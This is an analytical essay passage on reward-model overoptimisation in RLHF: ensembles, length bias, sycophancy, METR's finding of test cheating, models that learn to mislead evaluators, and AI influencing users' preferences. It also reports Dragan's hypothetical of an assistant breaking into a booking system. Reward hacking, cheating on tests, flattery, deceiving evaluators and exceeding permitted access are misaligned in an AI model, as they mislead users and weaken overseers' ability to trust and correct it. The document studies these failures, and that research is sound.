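A developer may want the policy to move away from the reference policy wherever the reward model can be trusted. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason not to rely on KL penalties alone, since they don't correct the reward model's errors. Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and lower an output's score when they disagree about it.

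*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. As an invented example, suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all give another answer a 3. Averaging ranks the first answer higher, by 4 to 3. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also ranks the second higher, by 3 to −4.

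The five reward models shared the same data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layers and the order of the data. Even so, neither pessimistic method showed any overoptimisation with best-of-n up to 12,500. Final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75 per cent higher when the researchers had mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy then performed much worse.

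This is some evidence that the decline comes from outputs poorly covered by the training data, since those are where the scores of models trained on the same data are most likely to differ. But averaging also improved the final scores, and it works by cancelling some of the individual models' errors, including errors on familiar answers, rather than by avoiding outputs on which their scores differ. The larger gain with mislabelled data suggests that part of the benefit came from reducing ordinary noise, although optimising against the average still led to overoptimisation with those data.

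Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels to test how disagreement between reward models changes during optimisation. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models in each set were about equally accurate. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less and less, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Optimisation therefore led to outputs on which equally accurate proxies disagreed.

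Ensembles built from different pretraining runs withstood optimisation better than ensembles from a single run, which suggests that the models' errors need to be reasonably independent. However, pretraining costs much more than training a reward model from an existing network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one network with three separate scoring layers, and reached gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. Separate networks added little in that experiment, although three scoring layers on one network would probably share more mistakes than separate networks would.

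No ensemble in *Helping or Herding?* eliminated reward hacking, because the reward models in each ensemble made some of the same mistakes. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In one case, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

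The bent relation shows how such unanimous errors can arise. Suppose five analysts each study 1,000 ordinary cases and fit a straight line. At a distance of 4, their predictions will typically differ by only a few tenths, but all will be about 3 too high. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal errors that arise because the data are consistent with different predictions, but not errors that come from the kind of model every member uses. Ackermann and colleagues describe a failure that an ensemble would miss, since misspecification affects every member in much the same way. An ensemble would also miss a shared bias in the labels, which could mislead all the reward models on familiar answers as well as unfamiliar ones.

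Pessimism can also reject good answers. If an unusual answer deserves a 9 and four of the five reward models give it that score, the lowest-score method will still treat it as poor if the fifth mistakenly gives it a 1. The further a good answer lies from the data, the more likely at least one model is to score it wrongly. Disagreement between the models shows that their scores for an answer are uncertain, which is a reason not to choose it yet. It is also a reason to have someone judge that answer, because the developer would learn more from a few labels there than from many labels on answers where the models already agree.

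## Which proxies fail in situations that people know well?

Biased labels can make a reward model wrongly score text of the kind people read every day, and a designer can choose a bad measure for a task that everyone understands. Failures like these count against the strong form of the claim, that most proxy failures happen outside the situations where people's preferences formed.

### Two games with a score

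OpenAI had a good reason to reward the score in CoastRunners, because human players who score highly tend to be skilled. Beforehand, the designers would probably have said they wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. The boat instead circled for power-ups while on fire, and anyone watching could easily tell whether they liked this.

The score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, is also an imperfect proxy. Steiner points out that the bricks further back are worth more points, so a system trained on the score will tend to hit those first, even if a person would rather finish the round sooner. This does little harm within the game because the system can only move a paddle. Unless there is a bug in the code, it will never be able to rearrange the whole universe to win, which nobody would want.

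Steiner credits this success partly to the small size of the game, but CoastRunners is also a small, closed world. People know what they want throughout both games, so the size of the domain their preferences cover can't explain why one proxy failed and the other worked. The way each game awards points explains the difference better. The boat can keep earning points by collecting the same power-ups repeatedly, without getting closer to the finish. A brick in Breakout disappears when the ball hits it, so earning points requires progress. A designer could look for repeatable sources of points by studying the rules, without asking how far the result might be from human play.

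CoastRunners fits Steiner's observation that people are usually just wrong about what optimising a proxy will produce. He thinks this is especially true of present-day AI, and that such failures currently matter more in practice than the ambiguous ones that interest him, though he bases this on judgement rather than a count of cases. He expects ambiguity to matter more when AI systems act on something as large as a galaxy. People can picture every state of a simple game such as noughts and crosses, but they understand only small parts of a galaxy, and their preferences about those parts may conflict in ways that never arise in the game.

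### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one worse.

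| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the labels favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
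| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The share not explained by length comes from comparing rewards before and after training within groups of answers of similar length. In the last row, a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length replaced the reward model. It worked about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets.

The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were only 48 and 52 per cent, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only training. They suspect that the KL penalty in that training discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

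The labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores follow length closely. If scores and lengths follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

On WebGPT, the reward model scores the longer answer higher in about 76 per cent of comparisons, while human labellers preferred it in 56 per cent. The difference doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong. A reward model that could learn only that people slightly prefer longer answers should give the longer answer a slightly higher score every time. But best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, and reinforcement learning can exploit a small lead over many rounds. A slight tendency in the labels can therefore become the main thing that optimisation rewards.

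The reward models' handling of their own training data provides better evidence of error. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each model ranked the comparisons it was learning from. Each model gave the two answers nearly equal scores in most comparisons. When it confidently chose the wrong answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. Unfamiliar outputs can't explain these mistakes, because the model had already trained on those answers.

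Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias by discarding comparisons until longer answers won and lost equally often. On Stack, this lowered the correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57 per cent of the time. This improvement required no labels from new regions. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length, though balancing also left less data to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62.

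It is less clear whether length bias made the answers worse overall, since the policies still beat their starting points. On WebGPT, the judges liked the answers of about 128 tokens from two modified training methods almost as much as the ordinary policy's 230-token answers. The extra hundred tokens thus raised the reward without a clear benefit, but they did not cause a reversal.

Newer models also write more after training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, using a reward model from 2025, lengthened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy by 15 to 21 per cent and those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy by 31 to 47 per cent. With one of these methods, the Qwen policy's win rate rose by 10.2 points, but by only 6.4 points after the benchmark corrected for length, so more than a third of the apparent improvement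 was due to length.

### Agreement and apologies

Assistants also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user questioned this, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when challenged in this way. Assistants that could identify the author of a poem often repeated a user's false attribution, and they praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

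Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encourages this by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model to those features, which correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

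Most people who ask which country grows the most rice presumably want the right answer. It is less obvious what someone wants when they share a poem and hope for encouragement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the replies. Without evidence of how people perceive them, false answers are safer examples of clear failure than warm feedback.

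In one widely noticed case from ordinary use, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the company had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings and too little to what users preferred over a longer period.

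A thumbs-up is a proxy for whether a reply helped. This proxy failed in a familiar kind of situation, since people already know that they may enjoy flattery and later regret acting on it. The quick withdrawal suggests that many people could tell something was wrong.

Later tests still find sycophancy. Wang and colleagues describe Beacon, a benchmark on which researchers tested twelve language models and found more sycophancy in larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at inferring what a user already believes. If they are right, a more capable model may please users more effectively even when the conversation is equally familiar.

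The reward model that learned to favour apologies is a simpler example. The policy exploited this bias so persistently that its training collapsed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives no figures for this case, so it can't show how common such biases are. But someone could have checked for this one before optimisation by adding an apology to ordinary answers and seeing whether their scores rose.

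### Code that passes without working

People who ask for a computer program usually want one that works, and automatic tests are a common proxy for this. A program can sometimes pass the tests without doing what the person asked. Here too, the people who set the task know well what they want.

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

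That rule gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that counting the same attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The highest figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the longest task in the test. But the cheating occurred on ordinary programming tasks, where people already know they want a program that works. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

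The result is weaker evidence about how the cheating arose, because METR was testing the finished model rather than training it. A high rate of cheating doesn't show which proxy OpenAI had optimised or how hard. The cheating could be a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, in which familiarity with a situation does little to prevent proxy failure.

### Is a bias harmless until optimisation amplifies it?

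Defenders of the claim can reply that a small bias may be harmless in familiar data and do harm only when optimisation amplifies it beyond the usual range. For example, readers may benefit from some extra detail but tire of too much. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise says that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. On this view, long answers and flattery are examples of extremal Goodhart that begin in ordinary data.

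To test the reply in the case of length, researchers would need people's ratings of answers that differ in length but are otherwise as similar as possible. They could then find the reward model's excess by subtracting those ratings from its scores, with both measured relative to an answer of average length. The choice of lengths matters, as two invented formulas show. If the problem is amplification, the excess might be 0.1L², where L is the length in standard deviations above average. If the reward model overvalues length from the start, it might be 0.4L.

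| Length, in standard deviations from average | Excess score under amplification | Excess score under error from the start |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Comparing a fairly short answer with a fairly long one would separate the two explanations, but looking only at heavily optimised answers, four standard deviations above average, would not. Under amplification, the short and long answers have equal excess scores, so the reward model still compares them correctly. If the error was there from the start, the reward model favours the longer answer by 0.8 points too much.

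Nobody has run exactly this test on the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied, but some of their results are relevant. When they tripled the strength of the KL penalty on WebGPT, answers grew only from 100 to 120 tokens, still below the 169-token average in the preference data. Length still explained about 85 per cent of the reward gain, so the reward model relied on length even when answers were not unusually long. That reliance could still have been correct at those lengths, since a 120-token answer may be better than a 100-token one.

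The results on Stack are harder to reconcile with pure amplification, because balancing the labels produced answers that were shorter than the starting policy's and better liked than the ordinary policy's. Wang and colleagues also describe a study in which process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning, gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. This kind of error is expected from the start, provided the longer steps were not unusually long.

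For sycophancy, optimisation can make a fault more common without making any single answer more extreme. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a tenth of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and are otherwise equal to the rest. If flattery gives an answer a 56 per cent chance of being preferred, roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for one feature, its reward is 0.24 points higher. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used in their standard training, optimisation multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about e⁶, or 400. Flattery rises from 10 per cent of answers to 98 per cent, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 2.2 nats. The reference policy could already produce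 all of these answers, and optimisation made them more frequent without making any of them more flattering.

In this example, the reward model scored flattery too highly from the start, and optimisation made the mistake common. To support the defenders' version, researchers would have to show that the reward model scores mild agreement correctly and makes errors only when agreement becomes excessive. They could write replies with the same facts and increasing amounts of praise, then compare the reward model's scores with the ratings of people who know the facts. They could also compare its scores for a correct reply and a false one that agrees with the user. If the false reply scores higher when both are ordinary in length and tone, amplification isn't needed to explain the error.

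In the existing results, optimisation sometimes reduces sycophancy and sometimes increases it. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, stronger selection made the chosen answer less likely to match a user's mistaken belief or repeat a false attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat false attributions. It was already sycophantic when that stage began.

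They also gave the same preference model an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. It then chose less sycophantic answers from the samples. The policy that wrote the samples and the preference model's training data had not changed, so neither explains the difference. The preference model apparently contained information that would have helped it choose better, but its usual scores did not fully reflect it.

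In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had only been pretrained, but present in every version with further training. Because the stages they examined include supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, the results suggest that the behaviour can appear before any optimisation against preferences. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. These models seem to have learned to give way more generally, since a small bias towards agreement should have changed the loosely held answers first.

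Even where the defenders are right about amplification, it supports the strong form only if the result is unfamiliar to people. Overlong answers don't meet that condition, because readers recognise them easily. Constant flattery is a harder case. Most people have met a flatterer, but few have relied every day on an adviser that almost never disagrees with them. To find out whether relying on such an adviser changes people's preferences, researchers would have to ask the same users repeatedly over months how much agreement they want, because ratings of single replies can't show such a change.

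## Do people's own judgements give out where optimisation leads?

Someone who uses a flattering adviser for long enough may come to want flattery, and will then rate the adviser more highly even though the advice is no better. Ratings can also mislead because people lack facts about what they are judging, or because they know the facts but have no settled preference. The claim about preference contexts describes only the last case. Gold reward models give every text a score, so evidence about that case has to come from human raters.

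### Missing facts, unsettled preferences and changed ones

The people fooled by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball lacked a fact. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, imagines a similar case in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. If the assistant breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation, the user gives a thumbs-up that they would withdraw if they knew how they got the table. If the assistant instead talks the user into wanting to eat somewhere else, the thumbs-up reflects a preference the assistant created. In both cases the user knows what they want when they give the rating, whereas the person unsure about having their brain copied has no settled view.

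All three failures can produce the same approving rating. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see whether the answers change:

| What went wrong | After people get the facts and more time | After a change of wording or order only | Compared with people who never used the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts were missing | Answers change and converge | Little effect once people know the facts | Little difference once both groups know the facts |
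| No settled preference | Answers still vary | Answers shift | Answers vary in both groups |
| The system changed the preference | Little effect | Little effect | The groups differ |

Real cases can mix these failures. A person with no settled preference is presumably easier to persuade, and may then stick to their first answer, as the people who put prices on unpleasant noises did. Asking the same person twice can therefore make an arbitrary answer look like a firm preference. Randomly assigning people to different wordings and comparing the groups is safer. Disagreement between individuals doesn't show that their preferences are unsettled, because two people with firm and opposite tastes will disagree whatever the wording.

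A difference between immediate and later judgements also doesn't show that a preference is unsettled. Dragan also imagines a user who would ideally like to be free of an addiction but, in the moment, gives poor ratings to an assistant that discourages it. If the user reliably says on calmer days that they want to quit, they have a settled view about which of their wishes should count. If the preference were unsettled, their answers on calm days would vary too. And if the user spent the weeks between judgements with the assistant, they could have changed their mind because of its influence rather than through reflection.

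### Labellers who could still tell

The best-known test of overoptimisation against human judgement comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), though its models are long out of date. OpenAI researchers trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising the same reward model under KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

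If labellers had lost the ability to judge, they would have picked the optimised summary about half the time. The researchers instead describe summaries that had become worse, which suggests that labellers still knew what they disliked even where the proxy had failed.

The same paper reports how often people agreed, but not how agreement changed as optimisation increased. The best labellers agreed with the researchers about 85 per cent of the time on the easiest comparisons, and the least proficient agreed with them about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same optimised policy. Those summaries may have been about equally good, so the low figure doesn't show that people find optimised text hard to judge. The researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on such pairs, but about 95 per cent of the time on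 comparisons they had discussed. The higher agreement may reflect conformity, or discussion may have brought out details that somebody missed.

Another of the paper's figures helps to separate mistakes from real indecision. Labellers agreed with each other on 72 per cent of the training comparisons. On comparisons with enough labels, taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Suppose that everyone, researchers included, picks the better summary with the same probability and makes independent mistakes. To agree 72 per cent of the time, each person must be right about 83 per cent of the time, since

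$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

A majority of three would then be right about 92 per cent of the time and match a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. If instead 56 per cent of the comparisons were toss-ups and everyone agreed about the rest, agreement would again be 72 per cent, but taking a majority would not raise it.

The observed 77 per cent is much closer to what ordinary mistakes would produce, although it would also fit if about a fifth of the comparisons were toss-ups. The margins of error are a few points, so that fraction is very uncertain. The summaries were mostly ordinary, so the result is useful mainly as a baseline. Repeating the calculation for increasingly optimised outputs would show whether toss-ups become more common, but not whether they came from equally good options or from unsettled preferences.

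### Convincing answers that are wrong

More recent evidence shows that people judge a model's outputs less accurately after optimisation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators on outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training against a reward model. The two tasks had known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

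For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

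Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more when they were right and did not know which version of a model they were judging.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
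| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's outputs were barely more often correct after training. To compare the same questions before and after, Wen and colleagues calculated the last row only from those the model got wrong both times. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's outputs. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

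Evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's attempt.

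This is a failure of knowledge. Evaluators wanted the right answer or a working program, and people working without a time limit had already established which answers were right. After the language model was trained with the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time about a choice between two answers, whereas people with no settled view would have been wrong about half the time. On the reading task, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, but their stated confidence is hard to interpret because the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt.

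When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This also suggests that the proxy was faulty but correctable, rather than that the question had no answer. The sample of programmers was small, the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant, and the models were small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters. Still, the study establishes that optimisation can make human approval less reliable even when people know exactly what they want. A decline in how well people judge is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the claim.

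### Which Bob should count?

If a system has changed what someone wants, giving that person more facts and time may not reveal a problem, because they may sincerely approve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the question of which of a person's preferences should count when they change over time.

In their model, a system takes a series of actions, and each action may change the person's "cognitive state". That state determines how the person would rate any action, including actions taken while they are in a different state. Write θₜ for the person's state at step t, and R for the rating that someone in a given state gives to action aₜ. Over H steps, a developer could add up the ratings in at least three ways:

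$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)}_{\text{by the initial self}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)}_{\text{by the self at each step}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)}_{\text{by the final self}}$$

One of their examples is about Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to exposure. The converted Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to exposure. Over ten steps, the totals are:

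| | By the initial self | By the self at each step | By the final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave Bob alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always expose him | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 800 consists of one rating of −100 from the original Bob and nine of 100 from the converted one. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings given at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, exposure scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three, exposure scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. If the final self does the rating, conversion scores higher even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to rating by the final self, because people compare answers after reading them, when anything persuasive in the answers has already had its effect.

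Letting the initial self decide has its own problem, though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, this rule keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a better rating at once but leaves the user disillusioned later, so only a system that looks further ahead will avoid it.

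The right rule can't be identified from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give the same ratings as Bob's to Diana, who is scrolling on her phone. When tired, as she is now, she dislikes being nudged to exercise. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even at times when she would be tired. Many people would side with the original Bob over the converted one, but with the energised Diana over the tired one. Yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the ratings and how states change must treat them alike.

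Each of the eight rules they compare either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it often forbids any action. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, it permits only doing nothing. The rule resembles Steiner's advice to listen to the pessimistic models of a person, with possible selves in place of models.

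This problem differs from the one the claim describes, because Bob can firmly rate every action in either state. The example also doesn't need an unfamiliar outcome, since people became conspiracy theorists long before AI systems existed. But the example does show that firm, stable approval can't prove a proxy has succeeded.

The model also doesn't separate changed preferences from missing facts. A cognitive state can include beliefs and moods as well as wants, because existing methods of learning from feedback mix them. If Bob's new ratings depend on a false belief and he would abandon them on seeing the evidence, his case is like that of the robot hand. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer could, in principle, use the ratings people would give if their beliefs were correct. They identify influence by comparing how a person develops with how that person would have developed if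 the system had done nothing. An experiment can approximate this comparison by randomly assigning some people to a group that doesn't use the system.

### Testing people who know the facts

None of these studies varied how unfamiliar an outcome was while making sure that people understood it. Wen and colleagues used familiar tasks and limited evaluators' time. The research on summaries varied the strength of optimisation, but only for the familiar question of what makes a good summary. On this evidence, the idea that people lack settled preferences about outcomes far from ordinary life rests mainly on argument and thought experiments. Kahneman's informal observations about lives saved and lives lost show that informed people can lack a settled preference, but he did not vary how unfamiliar the outcomes were.

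A direct test could ask people to choose between two ways of caring for an elderly parent. The most familiar pairs might compare a care home with a paid carer at home. Progressively stranger pairs could involve robot companions, simulated visits from relatives, and different ways of continuing the parent's life as a computer program. Both options in a pair should be about equally strange, and descriptions should be of similar length at every level so that complexity isn't mistaken for unfamiliarity.

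As in the earlier proposal, a separate group would rate how familiar each choice was. The researchers would publish the average ratings before a second group made its choices. The second group would get a full account of both options, unlimited time and a chance to ask questions, and would have to correctly answer a quiz about the consequences. Half of them, chosen at random, would read the case for option A first, and the other half would read the same text with the case for option B first. With 400 people in each half, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a single pair of options, and less for an average over many pairs.

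Reading order could also have a larger effect on strange pairs because participants find the two options almost equally good, so the researchers would need to compare that effect with the effect of a real improvement. They could add something that nearly everyone values, such as an extra week of holiday for the family, to one option for a random half of the participants.

Suppose that on familiar pairs the holiday moves choices from 50 to 73 per cent, a push of one point in the usual reward-model formula, and a change in reading order moves them from 50 to 55 per cent, a push of 0.2. Reading order then has a fifth of the holiday's effect. If the figures were reversed on the strangest pairs, reading order would have five times the holiday's effect. Closeness in value can't explain such a change, because it affects both pushes. Ordinary carelessness can't explain it either, because it should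 weaken both in about the same proportion.

If the claim is right, this ratio should rise with the unfamiliarity ratings, even among people who have passed the quiz, and the two halves should still differ if the researchers ask again a month later. It would count against the claim if the ratio stayed flat, or if it was already as high for care homes as for computer programs. If the effect of order rose with unfamiliarity only among people who had little time or did poorly on the quiz, missing facts would explain it. If the effect disappeared after a month, that would support Plott's view that people need time to discover their preferences.

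The researchers could connect the result to optimisation by having a language model write a thousand arrangements at each level and a reward model pick the highest-scoring ones. They would then compare these with unselected arrangements that had the same familiarity rating. If reading order mattered more for the selected arrangements, the reward model would be picking ones that confuse people for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

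The researchers could also train one reward model on the choices of people who read the case for A first, and another on the choices of people who read the case for B first. They would then optimise a policy against each model and have both groups rate both policies. If the claim is right, each group should like the other group's policy almost as much as its own on familiar questions, but much less than its own on strange ones. That would be the kind of proxy failure that Steiner's Relative Goodhart describes.

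Participants would still be making hypothetical choices, and people may care more consistently about a real parent than an imagined one. The strangest outcomes would also have to be simple enough to explain in full, which may exclude the very large and complicated ones that Steiner expects to cause the most trouble.
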